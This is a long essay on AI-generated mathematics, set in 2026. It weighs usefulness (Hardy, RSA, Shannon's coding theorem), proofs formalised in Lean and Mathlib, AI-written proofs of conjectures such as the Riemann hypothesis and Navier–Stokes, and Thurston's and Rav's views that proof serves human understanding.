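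If mathematics is a test of AI models, a problem is valuable because it is hard and its answer can be checked. This helps explain why the companies went after famous conjectures. In September, OpenAI heard a rumour that somebody had solved two Millennium problems and tried its new model on all the open ones, according to NPR's *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026). A company that only wants to know how good its model is learns this once Lean accepts the proof, even if nobody reads it. OpenAI says it also wants to help scientists, and in October it promised to fund workshops and conferences on understanding the major results that AI produces.

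### The argument for full automation

People could combine these ideas into an argument for leaving mathematics to machines:

1. A theorem is valuable because it is true and people can use it.
2. Its truth and its uses don't depend on who proved it.
3. Machines will find more theorems than people can, and find them faster.
4. So machines should do the mathematics, and people can stop.

Nguyen, DARPA and OpenAI do not go as far as this conclusion. Nguyen thinks it may take a community of mathematicians to interpret what an AI system produces, DARPA wants a collaborator for mathematicians, and OpenAI's May statement leaves people to choose the problems.

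The easiest premise to accept is that a theorem's truth and uses don't depend on its author, since a bridge stands up equally well whoever proved the theorems behind it. The other two premises are harder to assess. People often can't tell which theorems will be useful, many users need more than the theorem, and a faster supply of theorems doesn't always help them.

### Hardy and the secret codes

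In 1940, Hardy called a science useful if it increases people's material well-being and comfort, even indirectly. A year earlier, in *The Usefulness of Useless Knowledge*, Abraham Flexner had wondered whether ideas of usefulness had become too narrow, but Hardy chose the crude sense. He thought that by this standard school mathematics and a fair amount of university mathematics are useful and mostly dull, while the "real" mathematics of Fermat, Euler, Gauss and Riemann is almost wholly useless and can be justified only as art. He took comfort in this, writing that "real mathematics has no effects on war". Nobody had found a military use for number theory or relativity, and he thought it very unlikely that anybody would for many years.

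Boaz Barak, writing on Windows on Theory, answers Hardy with the examples of GPS, which has to correct its satellites' clocks for relativity, and public-key cryptography. RSA, the best-known public-key system, dates from 1977 and relies on a theorem Euler proved in the eighteenth century. In a toy version, a shop picks two primes, 3 and 11, and publishes their product, 33, and the exponent 3. To send the number 4, a customer computes 4³ = 64, divides by 33 and sends the remainder, 31. The shop raises 31 to a second exponent, 7, which it has kept secret, then divides by 33 and gets the remainder 4, the customer's message.

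This works because cubing a number and then taking the seventh power is the same as taking the 21st power. By Euler's theorem, the 20th power of any number that shares no factor with 33 leaves remainder 1 on division by 33, where 20 is (3 − 1) × (11 − 1). One more multiplication gives back the original number. Anyone who can split 33 into 3 and 11 can work out the secret exponent 7, since 7 times the cubing exponent 3 is one more than 20. Real keys use products of more than 600 digits, which no ordinary computer can factor in a practical time by any published method.

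Hardy can't dismiss this as trivial mathematics, because he named Fermat and Euler among the real mathematicians. Armies now use number theory to protect their messages, which is why DARPA's list includes factoring. On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had told the US government and plan to move their own systems to newer standards by the middle of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. The new standards rely on different mathematics, much of it about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. In August an OpenAI model had proved that one basic lattice problem is hard to solve even approximately, which is mildly reassuring but doesn't prove that the standards are secure.

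Hardy acknowledged that "time may change all this", and pointed out that nobody had foreseen how physicists would use matrices and groups. He also denied that mathematicians boast that their work is useless, and thought that none of them would regret an honourable application. His case for mathematics as an art does not depend on the claim that it is useless.

The same history is a reason not to choose research by its foreseeable uses. A funder who asked Hardy in 1940 about the uses of number theory would have heard from one of the world's leading experts that it had no practical ones. Von Neumann gave two similar examples, differential geometry and group theory. Mathematicians developed both as abstract subjects, and physicists found uses for one after a decade and for the other after a century. People remember these cases because the subjects turned out to be useful, and there may be many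 others that never did. The examples show that experts forecast badly, but they don't show that every part of pure mathematics will eventually become useful.

This makes it hard to tell a machine to look for useful theorems. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, the control theorist Eduardo Sontag doubts that people could just ask for mathematics when they need it. His examples are general relativity, which needed differential geometry, and quantum mechanics, which needed the theory of Hilbert spaces. Nobody had created these frameworks on demand. He expects machines to build stocks of theorems and concepts in advance, which he calls theorem mining, while people decide the direction and pick out the few results that matter.

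Barak is more cautious. Because uses can take decades to appear, nobody will know soon whether "artificial scholarly communities" choose questions as fruitfully as curious people have. He thinks it would be unwise to replace people with them in the meantime. A supporter of automation could answer that machines and people can work side by side. But that only supports adding machines, while the argument for full automation concludes that people can stop doing mathematics.

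Usefulness can also make a theorem dangerous. A fast method of factoring would be useful, but thieves would be among the first to use it, to break encryption. The companies argue that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, but this is true only if defenders can change their systems before someone else makes the same discovery.

### Whether users need the proof

Some users of mathematics need only the theorem. Suppose a museum wants a camera at at least one end of every corridor, using as few cameras as possible. This is the network problem from OpenAI's October release, so without reading the proof, the museum's engineer can give up looking for a fast method that guarantees better than twice the minimum.

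Communications engineers needed much more than Claude Shannon's 1948 theorem, which proved that a noisy channel has a capacity, a limit on how fast people can reliably send information through it. *Modern Coding Theory* (2007) gives the example of a channel that flips about 11% of the bits sent through it. Its capacity is one half, so in the limit of very long messages, two transmitted bits are enough for each bit of information.

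To prove that good codes exist, Shannon assigned each possible message a random string of bits. At rates below capacity, the average chance of an error over all such codes shrinks towards zero as the strings get longer. At least one code must do as well as the average. But the proof doesn't provide a practical code. A random code has no pattern, so the receiver may have to compare what arrives with every string in the code. If strings of 1,000 bits each carry 400 bits of information, there are 2⁴⁰⁰ of them, a number with 121 digits.

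Costello and Forney (2006), in *Channel Coding*, trace the long search for practical codes that followed. Engineers worked hard on codes with algebraic structure, but these turned out not to be the way to reach Shannon's limit. The codes that came close grew out of a probabilistic tradition. They include turbo codes, which did not appear until 1993. *Properties and Construction of Polar Codes* (2010) still listed finding practical encoders and decoders that reach the limit among the field's goals.

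Shannon's theorem was useful from the beginning, because engineers knew how far each code fell short of the limit and that none could beat it. His proof also contained a clue to finding better codes. It showed that codes without much structure are usually good, and the codes that eventually came near the limit were more like these than the algebraic codes were. Still, users waited 45 years for codes that good. Having the theorem sooner would not have helped them much unless somebody had also found the codes and decoders sooner.

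OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof is a more recent test. Engineers use the Navier–Stokes equations to calculate the flow of air over wings and of blood through medical devices. In *What does OpenAI’s fluid-dynamics breakthrough mean for real-world engineering?*, Kovac asked Justin Beroz, who runs a company that specialises in turbulence, how the proof affects engineering. Beroz said "not much". Florian Schaefer of New York University explained that engineers already treat the equations as an approximation that works well enough within certain limits. The breakdown of the equations in the proof is so contrived that it almost certainly has no direct relevance to any real fluid.

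Aircraft designers lack good simulation software. Beroz told Kovac that developing a new aeroplane can take ten years and cost $30 billion, and that roughly half of that time and money goes on physical prototypes and wind tunnels. Tristan Buckmaster, who worked on the problem, told NPR that a deeper understanding of the equations would probably give researchers new tools and lead to better models of turbulence and lift. That help would have to come from the proof's methods, but the paper was 166 pages long, and the Oxford mathematician James Maynard said it had been very difficult to extract any human understanding from it. Javier Gómez-Serrano of Brown University thought it could advance the field after "some serious re-writing".

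Even the theorem may not be the one people wanted. Howlett reported in *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?* that the proof seemed eligible for the prize only through a controversial loophole. Nguyen's comparison with GPS suits the museum's engineer much better than the aircraft designer.

### More theorems, faster

The premise about speed has the strongest evidence. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) examines OpenAI's October release. By OpenAI's account, 63% of the results fully settled their problem and another 27% settled special cases. Only 21% were counterexamples.

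The average result used as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues put very roughly at $100 to $1,000. OpenAI published results for fewer than one in ten of the problems it tried, so if the failed attempts cost about the same, each published result cost $1,100 to $11,000 with failures included. That is far less than a mathematician's annual salary. Famous problems can cost much more. NPR estimated the computing for the Navier–Stokes proof at $6 million to $10 million.

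Four days after the release, OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14 others. Leech and colleagues consider this normal for research mathematics. Even for the results with a Lean proof, nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. An engineer who used one of these theorems without reading it would be relying on a check that nobody had finished.

Machines are therefore likely to produce more theorems than people, and faster. For the argument to succeed, they would also have to choose questions well, turn existence proofs into working methods and explain those methods to the people who apply them. A machine could do all of this, and the Navier–Stokes paper's poor writing may be a temporary fault. If machines come to do all of it better than people, someone who values mathematics only for its uses will have no reason to employ mathematicians. Any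 objection would have to rest on some other value, such as the pleasure of finding a proof or the understanding people gain from it.

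## Proofs as engineered products

Formal proof makes checking a theorem a routine test and makes the engineering view almost literally true. In Lean, a theorem's statement is a specification, its proof is code that has to meet that specification, and the kernel accepts or rejects the code.

### A proof in three lines

This Lean code proves that the sum of two even numbers is even:

```
def IsEven (n : Nat) : Prop := ∃ k, n = 2 * k

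theorem sum_of_evens (a b : Nat) (ha : IsEven a) (hb : IsEven b) :
    IsEven (a + b) := by
  obtain ⟨r, hr⟩ := ha
  obtain ⟨s, hs⟩ := hb
  exact ⟨r + s, by omega⟩
```

- The `def` line defines "even". For a natural number *n*, `IsEven n` is the proposition (`Prop`) that some number *k* exists with *n* = 2*k*.
- The `theorem` line names the theorem and introduces two numbers, *a* and *b*, with two assumptions, labelled `ha` and `hb`, that they are even. The claim that *a* + *b* is even follows the colon, and `:= by` marks the start of the proof.
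- The first `obtain` line uses the assumption about *a*. Some number doubled gives *a*, so the line calls that number *r* and stores the equation *a* = 2*r* as `hr`.
- The second `obtain` line does the same for *b*, with *s*.
- The `exact` line offers *r* + *s* as the number that gives *a* + *b* when doubled. It leaves the equation *a* + *b* = 2(*r* + *s*) to `omega`, a tactic for whole-number arithmetic.

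The proof is a program in the ordinary sense. Evidence that a number is even is a pair consisting of a second number and a reason why doubling it gives the first. The program takes two such pairs and returns a third. The kernel then checks that the result has the type the statement requires, much as a compiler checks that a program doesn't add a number to a word.

Lean treats any two proofs of the same statement as equal, so nothing later in a library can depend on which one an author chose. Gauss's six proofs of quadratic reciprocity would all count as the same object. Formal proofs are therefore interchangeable, and in this respect they are more like engineered products than works of art.

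### Errors in the specification

The kernel can't check whether a formal statement is the one people had in mind. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London gives an example in *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on his Xena blog. A beginner might formalise Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* never equals *cⁿ* for natural numbers *a*, *b* and *c* when *n* is at least 3. The natural numbers in Lean include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the claim is false. Lean still accepts it as a statement, although nobody could prove it.

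That mistake would soon be noticed, but a statement easier than the intended one could go undetected. Buzzard found that about 38 of the 290 results with Lean code in OpenAI's October release had code that didn't state the main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. One of these papers is about Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in algebra open since 1960, and its code proves only a corollary.

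Some specifications are large pieces of software. The AI company Axiom has formalised the classification of finite simple groups, and anyone who wants to know what its theorem means has to trust about 5,600 lines of definitions. Buzzard had not met anybody who claimed to have checked them all carefully. He thought the best evidence for the statement being right was that Axiom's code proved it, presumably because a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false.

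A Lean proof may also fail to match the paper that comes with it. Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*, describes a study by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who showed that the Lean proof of OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result doesn't correspond to the written one. The theorem is still proved, but the Lean check doesn't show whether the written argument works.

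In August, Tao (2026) announced in *Palomar* a registry of Lean-verified mathematics to deal with such problems. An auditor has to read the statements and check that nobody has added extra axioms. Software does the second task well.

### Building and maintaining a library

Few interesting theorems have three-line proofs, and nobody wants to start each one from the definition of a number. The Lean project compares Mathlib with the standard libraries that programmers use instead of writing basic components themselves. People call building and maintaining such a library proof engineering.

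Mathlib had about 285,000 theorems and 135,000 definitions in August, many of them generated automatically (Rothgang 2026, *Introduction to Mathlib*). Some 770 people had contributed. In November it was over two million lines long (Taylor 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). When a contributor proposes a change, automatic tests check that the library still compiles, and other people review the code. Only 28 maintainers can give final approval.

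Mathlib is a single library because its maintainers think any part of mathematics might be useful in combination with any other. This only works if authors choose definitions that suit people in other fields. For example, Mathlib has no separate definition of a vector space (a collection of things we can add and scale, like arrows). It treats vector spaces as a special case of modules, which allow more general scaling factors, so any theorem about modules also applies to vector spaces.

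Some of these choices look strange. For example, Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function to be 0. An author can then state that two integrals are equal without assuming that they exist, as long as one exists exactly when the other does. If neither exists, both are 0 and the equation still holds. The theorem has fewer conditions for its users to check.

Proof engineers also split long proofs into parts that different people can work on. A project to formalise Carleson's theorem, a hard result about breaking functions into waves, had 28 contributors, many of them undergraduates or specialists in other subjects. The organisers wrote a detailed informal proof as a blueprint and charted how the lemmas depended on each other. A contributor could prove one lemma without understanding the rest, because Lean checked that the lemmas fitted together.

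Taylor and his collaborators do something similar in their own research. A paper on differential equations may run to more than a hundred pages and have five or six nearly independent parts, and a mistake in one can ruin the whole paper. Checking each part in Lean lets them take bigger risks with the next, so the engineering allows more creative work.

Proofs also need repair. Suppose the author of `IsEven` redefines an even number as *k* + *k* instead of 2*k*. The proof above still works, because `omega` can handle either equation. But if the proof had used explicit rewriting steps, including one that multiplies out 2(*r* + *s*), it would fail, because the new definition leaves no product to multiply out. The theorem would still be true, but somebody would have to fix the code.

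Changing a proof has no such effect on the rest of the library, because other proofs can depend only on the theorem's statement. But they can depend on the details of a definition, so a bad definition usually causes more trouble than a clumsy proof.

### The four colour proof

Mathematicians began arguing about proofs as products long before Lean existed. The four colour theorem, ninth in Wells's beauty poll, states that four colours are enough to colour any flat map so that neighbouring countries have different colours. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved it in 1976 with the help of a computer.

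Suppose some map needs five colours, and take one with as few countries as possible. If one of its countries had three or fewer neighbours, we could shrink that country to a point and colour the smaller map with four colours. When we put the country back, its neighbours would use at most three colours, so a fourth would be free. Every country in the smallest map must therefore have at least four neighbours. Appel and Haken compiled a list of well over a thousand arrangements of countries and showed that the smallest map would have to contain at least one of them. A computer confirmed that each arrangement allowed a similar reduction, so no such map exists and four colours are always enough.

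Anyone could run the program again, but no mathematician could realistically read through all the cases, as Enayat (2026) points out in *Mathematics in the Age of the Reproduction of Intelligence*. The proof lacked surveyability, which Ludwig Wittgenstein had thought central to proof. A proof is surveyable if a person can take it in and recognise it as the same proof again. Tymoczko, who later argued that mathematics is an art, thought the case challenged common assumptions about how proofs give us knowledge.

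People worried that the program used in the four colour proof might contain an error, and that nobody could see why the theorem was true. Georges Gonthier dealt with the first worry by formalising the whole proof in Coq, another proof assistant. This took him five years from 2000, according to *Theory-Level Autoformalization*. The second worry remains, because a formal proof can be as hard to understand as the calculation it replaces.

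### Proof as a social process

In 1979 the computer scientists Richard DeMillo, Richard Lipton and Alan Perlis raised a broader objection while attacking the idea that programmers should prove their software correct. They argued that people had misunderstood how mathematics gets its reliability. Mathematicians believe a theorem after others have read, criticised, generalised and used it. Nobody would do this for the long, dull proofs that programs work, they argued, so those proofs would never earn the same trust.

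In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply the argument to OpenAI's October release, which they call industrial pollution. Their three main criticisms concern specification, trust in the checker, and usefulness.

They illustrate the problem of specification with Euler's formula for polyhedra, which seemed proved until people noticed counterexamples such as picture frames and hollow cubes. Buzzard's findings show that they are right to worry about definitions. But they also predict that for truly interesting theorems, the refining of definitions will never end and formal provers will always report failure. The Riemann hypothesis is a clear counterexample. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) reported on a formal statement of it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* the year before the proof.

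Their second criticism is that the checker is also software, written by fallible people and running on other software. During the summer of 2026, Lean's kernel accepted some invalid proofs, including a supposed disproof of the Collatz conjecture, which is still open. DeMillo and Lipton report that nanoda, an independent checker, missed the same errors. One false result is enough to ruin a library, because any statement follows from a contradiction.

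This is a serious risk, but engineers can reduce it by using checkers with a formal guarantee, such as two of those that accepted the Riemann proof. People can also recheck the entire library when someone finds a bug. In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"*, the fastest independent checker checks all of Mathlib in 63 seconds. When someone finds an error in a famous paper, people can recheck the informal literature only by reading it.

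DeMillo and Lipton argue that a manuscript is effectively useless if a graduate student can't learn anything from it. That is too strong for users who need only the theorem, such as the engineer placing cameras in a museum. It is more convincing for mathematicians, who mostly want methods they can apply elsewhere. DeMillo and Lipton challenge the companies to send someone to a meeting of the American Mathematical Society to present one result and answer questions from the audience.

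The social process of checking continued after Alpöge released the Riemann proof, but people examined the statement and the tools instead of the argument. This persuaded experts that the theorem is true but taught them almost nothing about why.

### Seventeen million lines

Alpöge published a four-page note with the Lean archive, and Maier describes both. The note traces the argument back to Stepanov's method for counting the solutions of equations in finite number systems. The method builds a polynomial of degree *d* that vanishes *m* times at every solution. A polynomial of degree *d* has at most *d* zeros, counting repeats, so there are at most *d*/*m* solutions. Stepanov's method proves the analogue of the Riemann hypothesis for such systems.

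It isn't obvious what vanishing several times would mean for ordinary whole numbers. The decisive idea, which Alpöge credits to Claude, was to imitate repeated vanishing with a long chain of constructions called theta lifts. Alpöge wrote that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. He drafted a prose version with Claude that ran to more than 250,000 pages, and he chose not to publish it.

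The archive had 175,187 files, about 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and almost no comments. Besides the original hypothesis, it proves the analogous statement for Dirichlet *L*-functions, relatives of the zeta function that govern the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. It doesn't cover the wider families of functions that the name "generalised Riemann hypothesis" can also include.

A reader could learn little from the code in that form except that the theorems are true. According to Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, volunteers who mapped the code found that the final argument made up only 6.6% of the proof. The rest built the tools that the argument needed, including many established theories that Mathlib lacked. This breakdown at least shows where the new ideas are likely to be.

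The volunteers also tried to shorten the archive by automatically deleting everything the final theorems don't depend on. That would have removed at most about 8% of it, and they never got the trimmed version to compile. Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, published a complete rewrite in two editions. One has about 76,000 lines, roughly 99.6% fewer than the original. The other has about 300,000 lines and includes documentation and a guide for human readers.

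The rewrite proves the same five theorems, and Rubinstein reports that it passed every check, including those by six kernels. The original took 21 hours to compile on a powerful rented machine, Jay reports, while an ordinary computer with 12 processor cores can build the rewrite in an hour or two. The savings came from finding better proofs of the same results. Deleting unused code had hardly helped because most of the code was in use.

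Jay uses the original's ratio of lines to pages to estimate that the compact edition would correspond to fewer than 1,300 pages of ordinary mathematics. The same calculation gives about 5,100 pages for the readable edition, though both contain the same proof. Dense code needs more explanation per line, so neither figure is a reliable guide to how long a paper would be. But within a week, the proof has become small enough for a team of specialists to study.

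### Elegance, play and industry

Doron Zeilberger, a mathematician at Rutgers University, has defended computer proofs for decades and lists his computer as a co-author under the name Shalosh B. Ekhad. He thinks people admire short, elegant proofs because those are the only ones humans can manage. He considers theorems with such proofs shallow compared with those computers can prove, and he sees judging computer proofs by their elegance as a kind of chauvinism.

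Zeilberger is right that elegance is no test of truth, and the four colour theorem may have no short proof. But the Riemann rewrite shows that the length of a machine proof doesn't always reflect the depth of the theorem. Almost all of the original 17 million lines were unnecessary, and the shorter code is also faster to check and easier to reuse. Hardy would have called that economy, and even an engineer with no interest in beauty would want it.

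Another dispute is about whether formalisation is joyless, industrial work. In 2022, Michael Harris, a number theorist at Columbia University, answered his critics among Lean users in *Replies to my fan mail*, a post in his newsletter Silicon Reckoner. According to Harris, one of these critics, the mathematician Patrick Massot, had read an earlier post as an attack on people who formalise proofs without having any fun.

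Harris replied that he had heard reliably that formalising was great fun, and that he had no quarrel with people who enjoyed it. He objected to the rhetoric of those who promote mechanised mathematics and to the power of the technology companies that pay for it. He found formalisation boring, and compared finishing a program to weeding his garden. He said he would object to hiring machines as colleagues only if they didn't enjoy the work.

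People who formalise mathematics tend to describe it as play. Rothgang compares it to a video game, and Taylor to an addictive strategy game. By the test of origin, formalising a theorem by hand can resemble an art, since part of its value lies in doing it. This argument applies only when people do the work, so it doesn't cover the 13 million lines of Lean that Claude wrote for Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days.

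Harris also expected formalisation to remain a marginal concern for mathematicians, though he said money from the technology industry might change that. By November 2026, more than a dozen people in Taylor's field had verified their papers in Lean, mostly with AI writing the code.

### Taste in definitions

Harris and the Lean developers both value the work of getting definitions right. Harris calls writing down a definition "a creative act" and quotes Peter Scholze, a Fields medallist whose work Lean users have formalised, as saying that he cares most about definitions and once spent years finding the right one. *How to Formalize All of Mathematics* (Avigad, Buzzard and colleagues, 2026), written entirely by experienced formalisers, says that part of the joy of the work is adjusting concepts to make them more elegant and better suited to their purposes.

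A sphere-packing project showed why this matters in practice. A team was carefully formalising Maryna Viazovska's theorem about packing spheres in eight dimensions when the company Math, Inc. produced an AI-written proof in February 2026. The team tried to clean up the AI's code but found it easier to throw it away and start again, still with help from AI. Both versions met the specification, but other people could build only on the team's. Avigad and colleagues think a lousy formalisation of known results is worse than none.

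AI code has improved since then. Taylor wrote in November that it had been extremely poor in February and had become dramatically better. But in August Rothgang still judged it not good enough for Mathlib. Developers have put some AI-generated code in a separate library, Tau Ceti, which AI systems write following Mathlib's conventions. Axiom built its classification of finite simple groups there.

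A kernel can't check whether a definition is good. Engineers also have no formal test for whether an interface, the part of a component that others connect to, is well designed. They find out by watching people use it. Scholze's experience suggests that such choices may also have unplanned benefits. In 2020 he asked the Lean community to check one of his proofs that he still slightly doubted. Johan Commelin led the team, and according to slides on the Lean (2026) website, its members verified and simplified the proof without fully understanding it.

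## Understanding as a third aim

The work on Scholze's proof shows that a proof can meet every engineering standard while the people checking it still don't fully see why its theorem holds. Some mathematicians think a proof is mainly a means to human understanding, and that correctness and beauty matter largely because they help people understand. The geometer William Thurston, who won the Fields Medal in 1982, made the best-known case for this view in *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994).

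### Thurston's question

Thurston preferred to start by asking how mathematicians advance human understanding of mathematics. He thought "How do mathematicians prove theorems?" was a bad question to start from because it assumes that progress in mathematics consists of proving theorems. He noted that people who are new to computers sometimes print out the first 10,000 primes and then find that they didn't really want the list. He thought the dispute over Appel and Haken's proof of the four colour theorem similarly arose because people wanted to understand a proof as well as know that the theorem was true, and had little to do with doubts about the proof.

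Thurston meant more by understanding than following each step. The derivative of a function measures how fast the function changes, and he listed many ways to think of it, including the slope of a graph, the speed of a moving object, the best straight-line approximation near a point, and the result of a rule for rewriting symbols. For the function *x*² at *x* = 3, all of these give 6. The symbolic rule produces the number at once, but a square with sides of length 3 shows where it comes from. If the sides grow by a tiny amount *h*, the area grows by two strips of 3*h* each, or about 6*h* in total, plus a negligible corner.

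Thurston observed that the differences between such ways of thinking start to disappear when people translate them into formal definitions. Someone could therefore know Mathlib's definition of the derivative, and many theorems about it, and still lack most of a working mathematician's understanding of derivatives.

Understanding is also hard to put on paper. Thurston wrote that specialists in the same area can often explain the proof of a major theorem to each other in minutes. The same proof takes an hour as a talk, and as a paper it fills 15 or 20 pages that take hours or days to read. In conversation people draw, gesture and notice where the listener is stuck.

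### Two fields

Thurston's main evidence came from his own career. He began by working on foliations, ways of dividing a space into layers, like the pages of a book. He quickly proved several dramatic theorems, including one that determines exactly which spaces have a foliation. Within a couple of years, people were leaving the field and advising students not to enter it because Thurston was "cleaning it out".

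He didn't think the questions had run out. His papers relied on background that few readers shared, so newcomers struggled to learn the proofs. He also came to think that the field had offered other people too little. He had assumed that mathematicians wanted answers, but concluded that "more than the knowledge, people want personal understanding," and that they also needed credit for theorems of their own.

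He then turned to three-dimensional manifolds, spaces that look like ordinary space near every point. He conjectured that all of them have a certain kind of geometric structure, and proved this for an important class. This time he put most of his effort into teaching people how he thought. He sent notes every couple of months to a mailing list that grew to about 1,200 people. At a workshop in 1980 he found that he could explain some parts of the proof to topologists in two minutes, while analysts needed an hour's lecture first. For other parts, the reverse was true. He also held back theorems that he knew how to prove, so that others could find them. When he wrote his essay, the field was thriving.

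Thurston predicted that nobody would prove the full conjecture by extending his own proof, and Grigori Perelman's proof of 2002–2003 did use a very different method. Thurston had expected the logical value of his proof to be temporary, and expected it to matter more for how it helped people picture these spaces.

Two episodes in one career can't show that explanation made the difference, because the fields differed in other ways too. The second, for example, had a grand conjecture to aim at. Thurston was also defending himself. Arthur Jaffe and Frank Quinn had criticised mathematics that runs ahead of its proofs, and according to *Mathematical Illustration* (2026), his work on three-dimensional spaces was one of their examples. In *Response to comments on "Theoretical mathematics"*, they replied that he had described the kind of understanding a teacher might want to instil in students, and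 that he had steered the discussion away from the ultimate goal, a proof in the written record. Thurston himself acknowledged that people sometimes want a validated result only so that they can quote it.

In *As Thurston Says?*, Hanna and Larvor object that writers too often quote Thurston's essay, which had more than 900 citations by their count, as if one famous mathematician spoke for all of them. They describe a 2013 study by Inglis and colleagues in which 109 mathematicians judged a short argument from undergraduate calculus. Twenty-nine called it valid and 80 invalid. Some may have read it carelessly, but the result casts some doubt on Thurston's belief that mathematicians are good at spotting weaknesses in proofs. It casts less doubt on his claim that mathematics aims at understanding. Proof assistants can now do much of the checking, but mathematicians may still want to understand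 the proofs that have been checked.

### A machine that answers every question

In *Why Do We Prove Theorems?* (1999), the mathematician Yehuda Rav tested the value of proofs by imagining a machine called PYTHIAGORA. As Enayat describes it, a mathematician types in any properly stated problem and immediately gets the answer "true" or "false". Church and Turing showed that no real machine could do this for every problem. In a 1956 letter, Kurt Gödel considered a more modest machine and wrote that if it could find proofs fast enough, it could replace "the mental work of a mathematician concerning Yes-or-No questions" (quoted in *On AI and Progress in Mathematics*, 2026).

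Weatherall and Wolfson report that Rav thought a machine that could tell whether any mathematical statement is true would doom mathematics, because people invent their methods and concepts while they search for proofs. If proofs served only to establish truth, mathematicians with such a machine could stop proving things and spend their time on conjectures. Pelc (2014), in *Why Do We Believe Theorems?*, quotes Rav's comparison of proofs with scientists' experimental procedures. Someone who studies a proof learns strategies to use on other problems.

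The history of the four colour theorem illustrates this. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof, and mathematicians accepted it for eleven years. One case was a country with four neighbours, which may already use all four colours. Suppose that, going round the country, they are red, blue, green and yellow. Kempe starts from the red neighbour and follows only red and green countries. If this chain never reaches the green neighbour, he swaps red and green all along it. The colouring still obeys the rules, and red is now free for the country in the middle. If the chain does reach the green neighbour, it cuts the blue neighbour off from the yellow one, so he can free blue by swapping blue and yellow along the chain that starts from the blue neighbour.

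Kempe tried to handle a country with five neighbours by making two swaps at once. In 1890 Percy Heawood showed that the swaps can interfere, so the proof was wrong. A single swap still works, and Heawood used it to prove that five colours are always enough. Appel and Haken relied on it throughout their proof. PYTHIAGORA would have answered "true" in 1879, and mathematicians interested only in the answer would have had no reason to invent the swap.

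In *The Informal Logic of Mathematical Proof*, Aberdein gives Kempe's proof as an example of a failed proof that was useful. Such cases are part of why Weatherall and Wolfson hold that formal correctness is neither necessary nor sufficient for a proof to be valuable to mathematicians.

### From answers to lectures

A user could get proofs out of PYTHIAGORA, which is more than Rav's description suggests. "Does this theorem have a Lean proof of at most a million characters?" has a true or false answer, and so does "Does one of those proofs begin with a character from the first half of the alphabet?" Seven such questions pick out one character from 128, so a user could extract a complete proof with at most about seven million questions. This fails only if no proof that short exists. By Gödel's incompleteness theorem, some true statements of arithmetic have no proof at all in a given formal system,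 and for those the user would learn only that they are true.

Now suppose the machine prints the formal proof itself. Pelc imagined a similar case, in which journals require a machine-checkable proof with every theorem and keep the proofs in a central archive. He concluded that readers would gain confidence in the theorems but would learn no new ideas or techniques. He thought this unworkable because such proofs might be impossibly long, but Mathlib and Tao's registry are now much like his archive.

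The first release of the Riemann proof was a formal proof without an explanation. Rav had a general reason to expect people to learn little from such a proof. He argued that in a formal system, people manipulate symbols according to rules and no longer reason about groups or other mathematical objects. He overstated the loss, since Lean code uses named definitions that people chose for their meaning, and Sernau's team found a much shorter proof inside 17 million lines. A formal proof may contain the ideas, but extracting them takes a great deal of work.

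A readable proof would save people that work, and would give them most of what Rav valued, including the methods and the connections with other problems. They would still miss whatever the machine tried and abandoned, unless its developers released a record of its attempts. A machine that went straight to a correct proof of the four colour theorem would never have published Kempe's mistake. Enayat worries that there may be no one to ask how they came up with an idea. Shankar could at least read the model's recorded reasoning for the unit distance proof.

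Finally, a machine might lecture, giving topologists two minutes and analysts an hour and answering questions from both. Rav's argument would then show only that people have to learn from proofs, not that they have to find them. *The Siren Call of Silicon Leviathan* (2026) repeats Poincaré's joke about a machine that would turn assumptions into theorems as the machines of Chicago turned live pigs into sausages. The essay places the turning point at the loss of understanding rather than the arrival of the machine. By that standard, a machine that lectures well could be less of a threat than one that only answers.

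### What surveyability adds

Wittgenstein required a proof to be not only correct but also surveyable, which means that people can reproduce it and recognise it. He didn't require it to explain anything, and Enayat notes that a surveyable proof needn't be short or easy.

Suppose someone tries to prove that 1,000 + 1,000 = 2,000 by drawing two rows of strokes and then one long row, and a friend copies the drawing. Neither can tell by looking whether the copy has 2,000 strokes or 1,999. They would have to count, and counting relies on the ordinary number system that the strokes were supposed to replace. So the drawing might be correct, but people can't use it as a proof. Wittgenstein raised a difficulty of this kind for Russell's attempt to found arithmetic on logic.

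Surveyability therefore concerns what people can share. Two mathematicians may both feel that they understand a theorem while having different arguments in mind. If they can survey the proof, they can teach, criticise and correct the same argument. Being able to survey a proof doesn't guarantee insight, though. Anyone can repeat the round-by-round count of the knockout tournament and recognise it as the same count, but the total of 99 still looks like a coincidence.

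The requirement also exposes a weakness in the lecture. Someone may leave a good lecture with a clear idea of why a theorem holds, but if the proof is too long to survey, they have to trust that this idea is what makes the proof work. The mismatch between the written and Lean proofs of the Navier–Stokes result shows that such trust can be misplaced.

However, Wagner (2026) argues in *This proof which is not one* that telling proofs apart is tricky and depends on context. Lean treats all proofs of a statement as equal. Number theorists might say that the first Riemann archive and its 76,000-line rewrite contain the same proof if both rest on the same central idea, while the programmers who maintain the code would call them two different proofs. A proof may be surveyable for someone who only needs to recognise its main idea, but not for someone who has to check every line.

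### Is beauty understanding under another name?

In 1997 the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota claimed that when mathematicians call a piece of mathematics beautiful, they mean that it enlightens them. He thought they avoided saying so because they are uncomfortable with ideas that are vague and come in degrees, as enlightenment does. If he was right, people who value beauty and people who value understanding want the same thing.

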